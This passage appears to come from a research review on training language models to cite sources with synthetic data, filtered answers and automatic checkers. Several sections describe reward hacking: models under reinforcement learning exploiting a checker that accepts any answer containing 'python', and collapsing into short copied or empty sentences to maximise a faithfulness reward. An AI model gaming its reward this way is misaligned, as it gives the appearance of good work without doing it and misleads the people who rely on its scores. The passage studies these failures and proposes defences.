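The language-model experiment used the human summaries as its verifier, so it tested the early gains but not the pull toward a biased verifier. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to language models because it assumes a single correct set of coefficients, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that language may have no single true model. An attribution checker also accepts many different answers, so there is no obvious center for repeated filtering to pull the model toward.

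*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) has a result closer to citation filtering. It proves that repeated retraining on selected samples converges to the outputs with the highest reward. In the illustration, those are the blind-spot errors, which have the highest pass rate, at 95%. But both proofs describe the long run, and START stopped after three rounds.

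### Planted tricks and scattered mistakes

Experiments on tasks other than citation suggest that the kind of error a checker makes matters more than how often it makes it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a perfect checker of arithmetic answers, then used it to train two models with reinforcement learning. Random errors only slowed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format also only slowed it, because the models learned to avoid that format.

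Accepting wrong answers for a consistent reason did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, it was soon accepting almost every wrong answer, and accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's answers came to include imitation program output and arbitrary numbers, and accuracy fell to almost zero. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

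Naturally occurring errors did much less harm in a programming experiment. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks. One copy earned rewards for passing the original tests, which numbered about three per task and let some wrong programs through. The other had to pass about 105 different tests per task. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

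After 400 training steps, the model trained with the stricter tests was only 0.2 percentage points better on new tasks. The share of rewards that went to programs which failed the stricter tests didn't grow, even in a run twice as long. But Zhang checked all 2,821 of these rewards and found that 48% went to programs with real bugs.

Zhang found the same wrong outputs in samples from the untrained models, and concluded that training had selected existing mistakes without teaching the models to exploit the tests. The wrong programs also varied (all 55 in the largest group were different), so there may have been no general trick to learn. Including "python" works on every question, whereas a bug that gets past three particular tests works on only one. A checker's blind spot is therefore probably most dangerous when one simple habit exploits it on every question.

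### When models learn to copy

Copying from the passages is one such habit. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models with a faithfulness reward, which was the share of an answer's sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B classified as supported by the passages. They counted a word as copied if it was part of a run of at least five words taken directly from the passages, and a sentence as copied if at least half its words were. They called the other sentences *authored*.

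Before any training, the checker rejected sentences the models wrote themselves 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones, depending on the model and the questions. In a separate set of answers, human labelers found errors in 12.2% of the models' own sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, so the checker is mostly right to accept copied sentences. The problem is that the reward doesn't distinguish between copying a sentence and writing one that the source supports.

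If c is the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and authored sentences that the checker accepts, the reward is

R = s_a + c × (s_c − s_a).

For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, copied sentences score 95.8% (s_c) and sentences the model writes itself score 84.7% (s_a). If the model went from copying 20% of its sentences to copying 80%, its reward would rise from 86.9% to 93.6% without any improvement in the sentences it writes itself.

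Pham and colleagues mainly used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. They also tried two common defenses, a penalty for moving too far from the original model and a penalty for copying. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. A sentence counts as empty if the checker accepts it from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The table gives empty sentences as a share of supported authored sentences.

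| Training | Reward | Expected short answers included | Words per answer | Copied words | Refusals | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 45.5% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 27.6% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO, penalty for moving away | 92.3% | 41.8% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO, penalty for copying | 92.0% | 20.2% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
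| Preference optimization | 94.6% | 41.8% | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |

Plain GRPO nearly maximized the reward with very short answers that were mostly copied. Each penalty reduced copying compared with plain GRPO but led to more refusals and emptier sentences. With Llama-3.1-8B, plain GRPO produced answers such as "A film was made." The reward reached 99.8%, but the answers included only 0.5% of the expected short answers.

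Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), rewards sentences instead of whole answers. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied or empty. Otherwise, if the checker gives it a probability p of being supported, its credit is

credit = 1 − ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5), or 0 if p is below 0.5.

A probability of 0.75 gets a credit of 0.58, and a probability of 0.95 gets 0.93. Each sentence's score is its credit minus the average credit of all sentences in the eight answers sampled for the question, divided by the standard deviation. If one of four sentences gets a credit of 0.93 and the others get none, it scores about +1.7 and the others score −0.6 each. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence its answer's score, so a copied sentence scores higher when the sentences around it are good. Of the sentences whose probability it changed, ordinary GRPO raised the probability of 72% of the copied ones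 and 76% of the supported, informative authored ones.

The team tested ASC with four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on five sets of questions, three of which supplied no training questions. In the median case, the share of authored sentences with errors fell by 38%, as judged by a language model not used in training. The number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by 46%, measured with a different checker. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the models copied less after ASC training than before. When Pham and colleagues removed the rule against copied sentences, Qwen3.5-9B copied more after training than before.

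On 250 ELI5 questions, human annotators found 24.8% of ASC's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% of untrained Llama-3.1-8B's. Two language models compared whole answers and rated ASC's about as good as the untrained models' and better than those from the other forms of GRPO.

ASC didn't always have the lowest error rate. For Qwen3.5-4B, GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the original model reduced errors to 3.1% of authored sentences, compared with 5.4% for ASC, but the GRPO model refused 44% of the questions. ASC refuses too rarely when the passages don't contain an answer, and it counts a close paraphrase as original writing.

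Most of these results concern reinforcement learning, which optimizes much harder than one round of filtering. GRPO sampled new answers and updated the model at each of its 922 steps. But weaker optimization also produced some of the effect. Choosing the best of eight answers by reward, without any training, increased copying for every model and set of questions. A single round of preference optimization raised copying from 38.8% to 53.4%. Even when both answers in each pair copied about equally, it rose to 44.9%. Filters that require full support for every statement probably also increase copying, but less strongly.

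### Ways to limit the problem

The simplest precaution is to use few rounds. In the 95% case, total errors are lowest after the second round, and START made most of its gains in the first. Researchers can't use the checker's pass rate to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising. Roe and colleagues' results also favor restarting from the original model in every round, at least for preference optimization.

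Human audits can reveal errors that the checker accepts, but they are better at finding a serious blind spot than at showing that it is slowly growing. In the illustration, people reading 100 statements written after round 3 would expect to find about 19 errors in the 95% case and 3 in the 50% case, a difference that is easy to see. But detecting the rise from 17.7% to 18.9% between rounds would take about 15,000 statements from each round.

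Published audits are often much smaller. In *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), people rated the support for 30 statements that had passed two automatic filters and 30 that had failed at least one, and the averages were 4.15 and 2.49 out of 5. The filters clearly selected better-supported statements, but if 5% of those that passed shared a particular flaw, a sample of 30 would contain only one or two of them. In *Improving Retrieval Augmented Language Model with Self-Reasoning* (2024), human and automatic citation scores ranked different systems in the same order. This agreement supports using automatic scores to compare systems, but it doesn't show whether the scores stay reliable over successive training rounds of one model.

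Another precaution is to evaluate with a different checker, as CaLF does. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) used an entailment model to build its training data and then scored the results with GPT-3.5 as well. The two models' scores were quite different, but both were higher for the same answers. Using a second checker makes it less likely that a gain reflects the first one's quirks, but it doesn't detect writing habits that both score highly. In Pham and colleagues' test, the share of authored sentences that a second checker accepted rose from 82.5% to 96.1% under plain GRPO, even as the answers shrank to 14 words. Researchers also need to measure correctness, length, copying and refusals.

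Real data can counteract the drift. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) cites earlier work in which adding real data to each round stabilized retraining and kept the model closer to the real distribution. In the 95% case, blind-spot errors would shrink if more than about 10.5% of each round's training statements came from error-free human examples, because 0.895 × 0.95 ÷ 0.85 is about 1. If each round used 5,000 answers of similar length, people would need to write about 530 of them, which could be reused in every round.

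New synthetic questions that target a model's weaknesses may also help. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* that training on accumulated synthetic math problems improved some skills a model already had, such as handling money, but made it worse at algebra and scheduling. Their method writes new questions about the skills a model fails at, uses a strong outside model to check the answers, and retrains the same base model on all the data so far. For one 4-billion-parameter model, the average score on four reasoning tests rose from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% after training on human data. A citation system could similarly ask for more answers that need two sources, but this would help only if its checker can recognize good ones.

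SelfCite avoids an outside checker's blind spots by relying on the model's own probabilities, but its slight preference for long citations returned with more training, even though Chuang and colleagues had balanced the lengths. Increasing the number of preference pairs from 2,000 to 8,000 lowered citation F1 on HotpotQA from 71.5 to 64.4 and lengthened the average citation from 106 tokens to 195. They suggest that the model had drifted from the answers in its training pairs and overfitted to their biases. To limit this drift, their three-round version drew new answers from the latest model each round.

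### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether repeated filtering magnifies a citation checker's errors. Naboulsi studied fabricated citations in models that others had trained, and so could not change what the training rewarded. Zhang's comparison of two sets of tests is the closest template for such an experiment, but it concerns code and reinforcement learning.

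A citation version of the experiment would train the same model on the same questions for at least five rounds, once with each of two filters that differ only in one known blind spot. For example, one filter might accept copied sentences with a wrong date, while the other rejects them. People who don't know which filter was used would label a fixed number of statements from every round by type of error. The experiment should compare training with and without preference optimization, and measure how often each type of statement passes the filter. If the formula is right, wrong dates would become more common only when statements containing them pass the filter more often than well-supported statements.

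## How synthetic data compares with prompting, human demonstrations and stronger teachers

Whereas a test of whether repeated filtering magnifies errors would compare two filters on the same data, a test of whether synthetic data is worth using would compare sources of data. Researchers would train copies of one base model on the same questions and passages, with the same number of example answers, and change only who wrote the answers: people, the model itself or a stronger model. Another copy would get a carefully written prompt and no training. Either every example would go through the same filter or none would, because otherwise the filter's effect could be mistaken for the writer's. People, or a checker that wasn't used for filtering, would then judge the results.

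Datasets with equal numbers of examples aren't always the right ones to compare, though. A person may spend 15 minutes on an answer that a model writes in seconds, so a company might prefer to compare datasets that cost the same.

No published experiment on writing cited answers appears to meet all these conditions. SynQA's test against human-annotated data comes closest, but its models only selected evidence for answers that were already written, and its synthetic dataset was several times larger than the human one.

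### What people wrote and rated for WebGPT and GopherCite

Human demonstrations came first. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) paid 56 contractors to answer questions, mostly from ELI5, using a text-only web browser. The contractors searched, followed links and saved extracts as references, then wrote answers that cited them. Training on both the recorded commands and the answers taught GPT-3 to search as well as cite. The contractors also compared pairs of model-written answers.

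| Kind of data | Number | Average time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 6,209 | 15 minutes | about 1,550 hours |
| Comparisons | 21,548 | 10 minutes | about 3,590 hours |

When comparing answers, contractors checked whether reliable references or common knowledge supported each claim. They didn't have to research whether the claim was true. Two contractors agreed on the better answer 73% of the time.

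A reward model trained on the comparisons predicted which answers people would prefer. The best system drew 64 answers from the largest GPT-3 model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers to those from the same model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time, and to the contractors' own answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues argue that a model that only imitates its demonstrators wouldn't be expected to be preferred over them more than 50% of the time.

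More demonstrations helped much less. Each doubling of their number raised the model's predicted score by about 0.13, which means people would prefer the new model's answers about 53% of the time. At that rate, matching the gain from choosing among 64 answers would take nearly six doublings, or roughly 350,000 demonstrations. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but it suggests that the contractors' time was better used judging model answers than writing more answers themselves. Later systems also sample answers and select among them, but they use an automatic checker instead of the reward model.

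Human judges can also miss problems. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly.

GopherCite, introduced in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), writes an answer together with word-for-word quotations. Within a quotation, it can produce only text that appears in the retrieved documents, so it can't invent quotations the way ChatGPT sometimes did when it extracted evidence for FRONT. Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The second judgment still matters because a genuine quotation can be irrelevant.

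### WebGLM's model-written answers

*WebGLM* (2023) used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, instead of contractors to write its training data, which consists of cited answers to ELI5 questions based on web search results. The dataset has about 45,000 examples, seven times the number of demonstrations in WebGPT.

The filter used ROUGE, a measure of how many words two texts share, to compare each answer with the sources it cited. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *WebCiteS* that shared words don't establish support. Of the two statements about the Øresund Bridge, the one with the wrong year would get the higher ROUGE score because it copies the passage's wording. Entailment models sometimes make this mistake too, but a filter that only counts words can't avoid it.

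People rated the accuracy of WebGLM's citations, so the evaluation didn't depend on the measure used to select the training data. But a comparison with WebGPT can't isolate the effect of replacing human answers, because the two systems use different base models and amounts of data, and WebGPT's demonstrations were also used to teach the model to browse.

### Seven ways of training Llama-2-13B

*Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving* compares START with six other ways of training Llama-2-13B. The table gives citation F1 in percent, as scored by TRUE.

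| Method | Who wrote the training answers | TRUE used in training | ASQA | ELI5 | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | no training | no | 38.9 | 16.5 | 25.4 |
| Distillation from Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-70B | no | 56.9 | 26.8 | 29.5 |
| Distillation from Mixtral-8x7B | Mixtral | no | 64.2 | 34.6 | 43.1 |
| AGREE | the model itself | yes | 65.4 | 18.4 | 33.3 |
| Self-RAG | people and OpenAI's models | no | 70.8 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
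| APO | people and several models | no | 71.2 | 25.2 | 39.6 |
| Fine-grained rewards | ChatGPT, then the model itself | yes | 74.1 | 54.5 | 34.8 |
| START | the model itself | yes | 80.0 | 65.6 | 58.2 |

On ASQA, a model trained on its own answers ranks first, and the two distilled models rank last among the trained models. But distillation from Mixtral beats AGREE, Self-RAG and APO on ELI5, and only START beats it on StrategyQA.

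The methods also differ in many ways besides who wrote the answers. The amount of training data ranges from about 3,000 questions for fine-grained rewards to more than 145,000 examples for Self-RAG. Self-RAG and APO, unlike START, were trained on questions from ASQA. The scores for AGREE, Self-RAG and APO come from earlier papers. AGREE's score probably includes its repeated searching, because its recall here is 64.0% and neither version of Llama that Ye and colleagues trained passed 58.5% without the extra searches.

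The two highest scores on ASQA belong to methods that used TRUE in training, so they may partly reflect its biases. Human ratings suggest that this affects the score of the model trained with fine-grained rewards. Its average recall was 13 points higher than that of the model distilled from Llama-3-70B when measured with TRUE, but its share of fully supported statements was only 4 points higher when judged by annotators.

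Even the gain over prompting is uncertain, because the prompting score depends on the prompt and the model version. For the chat version of Llama-2-13B on ASQA, Asai and colleagues' figures give a citation F1 of about 26, while the APO paper reports 55.8. Measured against 55.8, START's lead over prompting shrinks from 41 points to 24.

The two distillation rows are a better comparison with START because they use the same questions and synthetic documents, and differ only in the answers and the training procedure. Without preference pairs, START scored 57.0 on ASQA after three rounds. So when the student learned only from good examples, training on Mixtral's answers worked better than training on its own filtered answers. START scores higher than the distilled models only with preference pairs, which they didn't have. FRONT combined preference pairs with a stronger teacher, and its 13-billion-parameter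 model came within 4 points of START on ASQA and 6 on ELI5 without using TRUE in training. The results show that a model can perform similarly without a teacher, but not that its own answers are better training data than a teacher's.

### APO's human-labeled data

APO stands for Automatic Preference Optimization, the method in Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who tested checkers in *AttributionBench*.) It might seem to represent human demonstrations in the table, since the START paper describes its first 6,330 examples as human-labeled. But people wrote few of these answers from scratch:

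- 3,508 come from Liu, Zhang and Liang's study of generative search engines. The search engines wrote the answers, and people judged the citations.
- 1,916 come from HAGRID, a dataset that people and a language model produced together.
- 906 come from ExpertQA, which has questions from experts and answers with sources.

More than half of the examples are model-written answers with human labels. The table doesn't include a model trained only on human-written answers.

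APO's second stage uses 95,263 synthetic preference pairs. The model from the first stage writes answers to questions from seven datasets, and a released Self-RAG model judges whether each cited passage is relevant and supports its sentence. The first-stage model then writes a good and a bad version of individual sentences. Suppose one passage reports that the space shuttle Discovery carried the Hubble telescope into orbit in April 1990, and another reports that Atlantis launched the Galileo probe in October 1989. The pairs could include these sentences:

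| Kind of sentence | Example |
|---|---|
| Good | Discovery carried Hubble into orbit in April 1990. |
| Fabrication | Engineers had tested Hubble for three years before its launch. |
| Mixed-up sources | Atlantis carried Hubble into orbit in April 1990. |
| Omission | Discovery carried Hubble into orbit. |
| Based on an irrelevant passage | Atlantis launched Galileo in October 1989. |

For a good sentence s⁺ and a bad one s⁻, the training loss is

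loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(s⁺) ÷ P₀(s⁺)) − log(P(s⁻) ÷ P₀(s⁻))]).

P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a sentence, P₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage, β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good sentence becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Standard preference optimization applies this formula to whole answers. On ASQA, comparing sentences gave a citation F1 of 71.2, while comparing whole answers gave 67.1. The model also trains on first-stage examples at regular intervals to keep it from overfitting to the pairs.

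The first stage alone reached a citation F1 of 63.5 on ASQA. Adding the synthetic pairs raised F1 by 7.7 points on ASQA, 7.0 on ELI5 and 9.2 on StrategyQA. Whether the pairs work better than fine-tuning on just the good sentences depends on the dataset. That fine-tuning lowered F1 to 61.4 on ASQA but raised it to 32.5 on ELI5, compared with 25.2 for the full method. Those ELI5 answers contained fewer of the expected claims (10.6% against 13.5%), as is usual when citations improve on this dataset.

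### People editing what models write

WebCiteS, a Chinese dataset of about 7,000 cited summaries of web search results, also combines human and model work. Annotators first marked the useful parts of each search result. ChatGPT, later joined by a smaller model, drafted summaries from these extracts. Annotators then chose the better draft, corrected it and added the citations. The editing was substantial, with an average of 74 single-character changes between a draft and its final version, which averages 167 characters.

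Deng and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same open models. They scored with an entailment model only after people had made the citations, so the scorer did not influence the training data. They measured whether anything in the search results supports a sentence and whether the sources cited in the sentence support it. The table gives percentages, and the citation F1 uses different rules from ALCE's.

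| Model | Training | Citation F1 | Supported by any source | Supported by cited sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | prompting | 8.4 | 73.4 | 9.8 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | fine-tuning | 74.4 | 87.1 | 79.4 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | prompting | 54.1 | 85.0 | 60.0 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | fine-tuning | 76.1 | 89.4 | 81.3 |
| Baichuan2-13B | prompting | 47.4 | 76.2 | 52.3 |
| Baichuan2-13B | fine-tuning | 69.8 | 81.0 | 74.4 |
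| ChatGPT | prompting | 67.8 | 84.7 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4 | prompting | 71.8 | 81.1 | 75.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the models' answers were already fairly well supported by their sources. Fine-tuning ChatGLM3-6B raised the share of sentences supported by any source by only 4 percentage points, but raised the share supported by the cited sources by 21, so most of the improvement came from citing the right passage.

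That improvement was much smaller when Deng and colleagues gave the models full web pages, divided into 11 passages on average, instead of the short extracts used in the training examples. On the extracts, the fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B scored 76.1 and ChatGPT, a larger model that was prompted, scored 67.8. On the full pages, ChatGLM3-6B fell to 51.9, below ChatGPT at 58.2.

WebCiteS shows that training on partly human data can greatly improve on prompting, but it doesn't show what the people contributed. To find out, the team would have had to train another copy of the model on ChatGPT's unedited drafts with model-generated citations.

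### Adding synthetic data to a small human dataset

In their study of sub-sentence citations, Chen and colleagues also tested how much synthetic examples added to the 500 human-annotated ones. Qwen2.5-7B's score, which measures word overlap with human-annotated citations, was 46.2 without training, 73.2 after training on the smallest dataset and 76.5 after training on the largest. According to the paper's text, the smallest dataset contained only human examples, but according to its table, it also contained 500 synthetic ones. Either way, training on the smallest dataset brought most of the improvement, and further synthetic examples added about 3 points. The study did not test synthetic data alone.

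Evidence from other tasks is clearer. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, combined about 1,000 human examples per task with 100,000 synthetic ones. They either mixed the two or trained on the synthetic examples first and then the human ones. The table gives accuracy for the science questions and standard quality scores for the other tasks.

| Task | Student size | Human examples only | Mixed | Synthetic first |
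|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 1 billion | 38.1 | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| Science questions | 8 billion | 77.1 | 85.4 | 85.7 |
| Translation | 1 billion | 69.9 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Translation | 8 billion | 83.1 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 1 billion | 38.6 | 40.5 | 42.8 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 8 billion | 42.4 | 43.4 | 44.3 |

Liu and colleagues recommend training on synthetic data first. That order scored highest each time, but outside summarization it changed scores by at most about half a point. Adding synthetic data at all made a much larger difference, especially for the smallest student model. Most of the benefit came from the first part of the synthetic data, and returns diminished well before 100,000 examples.

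APO uses the opposite order, with partly human data first and synthetic pairs second. Nobody appears to have tested both orders on citations. Training on human examples last might help correct habits the model learned from synthetic ones, such as avoiding sentences that need two sources.

### When a stronger teacher helps

Liu and colleagues also tested how the benefit of a teacher changes with the amount of data. In their form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each word, which give it more information than the finished text alone. With 10,000 general instructions, distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning by up to 5 points. The advantage shrank as the data grew and had disappeared by 939,000 examples.

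In that experiment, the teacher was trained on the same examples as the student, so it eventually added little. With a stronger teacher that had broader training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the student gained about 4 points even when trained on all the data. Most citation datasets have fewer than 50,000 examples, within the range where a teacher helped most.

A more capable teacher isn't always a better one, however. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine teacher models by training students on each one's answers to the same mathematics questions. It used only questions that all nine had answered correctly, yet the teachers with the highest test scores did not consistently produce the best students.

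Hu and colleagues propose choosing the answers that are easiest for a particular student to learn from. They estimate the cost of learning an answer as

cost = (1 − λ) × d_A² × ‖μ_A‖² + λ × d_A × d_Q × (μ_A · μ_Q).

Here d_A measures how improbable the answer's words are under the student model, on average, and d_Q does the same for the question. The vectors μ_A and μ_Q are averages of the student's internal representations of the answer and the question, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. For each question, the method picks at random from the correct answers for which the formula gives the lowest values. It then trains the student, recalculates the values and repeats.

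Using the full formula to choose among answers from up to 30 teachers raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average over six tests to 60.3, compared with 56.8 for the best competing method. Using only the part that measures how predictable an answer's words are gave an average of 31.5.

A larger or stronger model does not always teach citation better. In the START paper, Mixtral-8x7B was a better teacher than the larger Llama-3-70B on all three datasets, by 7 to 14 points. In AGREE, a stronger model's answers improved Llama's citation recall on ASQA but not on customer-support questions. Testing several teachers in a small trial would therefore be safer than choosing one by its general ability.

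Applied to cited answers, Hu and colleagues' rule might favor copying, because the student can easily predict a sentence copied from a passage in its input. Attribution checkers already tend to reward copying.

### What the data costs

WebGPT's contractors needed about 15 minutes per answer. At that rate, people would take more than 11,000 hours to write as many answers as WebGLM's dataset contains. They would probably be faster if they didn't have to search for sources, but harder questions can take far longer. OpenScholar's experts spent almost an hour on each answer. WebCiteS needed 27 annotators and 8 quality inspectors, all trained for a month, even though models wrote the drafts.

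Synthetic data replaces most of this work with computation. START ran on eight A100 GPUs, and its three rounds of generating, filtering and training take a long time, according to the paper. The papers don't report costs in a form that allows a direct financial comparison.

A modest amount of human work may still be worth paying for. In the illustration of repeated filtering, about 530 human answers were enough to keep blind-spot errors from growing. Writing them would take about 130 hours at WebGPT's rate and about 500 hours at the rate of OpenScholar's experts. WebGPT's results suggest that people could instead spend this time judging model-written answers. Their judgments could also help set a checker's threshold and test the finished model.

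### Whether current models still need the training

The gap between prompting and training is narrower for newer and larger models than for the small models of 2023 and 2024. On LongBench-Cite, SelfCite's training brought an 8-billion-parameter model close to Anthropic's citation service, but on the shorter passages of *CiteEval*, the LongCite models did much worse than prompted GPT-4o. These results and those for full web pages in WebCiteS suggest that small models trained to cite do best on material like their training data, while large prompted models handle changes of format better.

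For small models, retrieval can matter as much as training. Saxena and colleagues found that adding retrieval to Llama-3.1-8B raised its citation correctness on FEVER from about 27% to 77% when the model cited sources as it wrote. They conclude that fine-tuning is a useful addition to retrieval but can't replace it. Their evidence about training is limited, though, because they tested only two fine-tuned systems: LongCite-8B and a much older type of model built to predict citations in scientific papers.

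Onweller and colleagues found in 2026 that frontier models still make many citation errors when they run their own searches. But such evaluations don't measure what prompting alone can do, because companies rarely disclose their training data, and a "prompted" commercial model may already have trained on thousands of cited answers, including synthetic ones.

Open models allow a cleaner comparison between training and prompting. In Yu and colleagues' 2026 experiments with Llama-3-8B, the best training method scored about 18 points higher than prompting on citation F1. DR Tulu's training roughly doubled Qwen3-8B's average score for long research answers, though that score covers much more than citations.

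Training could also help larger systems whose remaining errors are citation mistakes. Most of the errors that Hirsch and colleagues traced to the final writing step of AI-Q were of this kind, which the training targets directly. It would help less with a system that fails to find the right source or misreads it.
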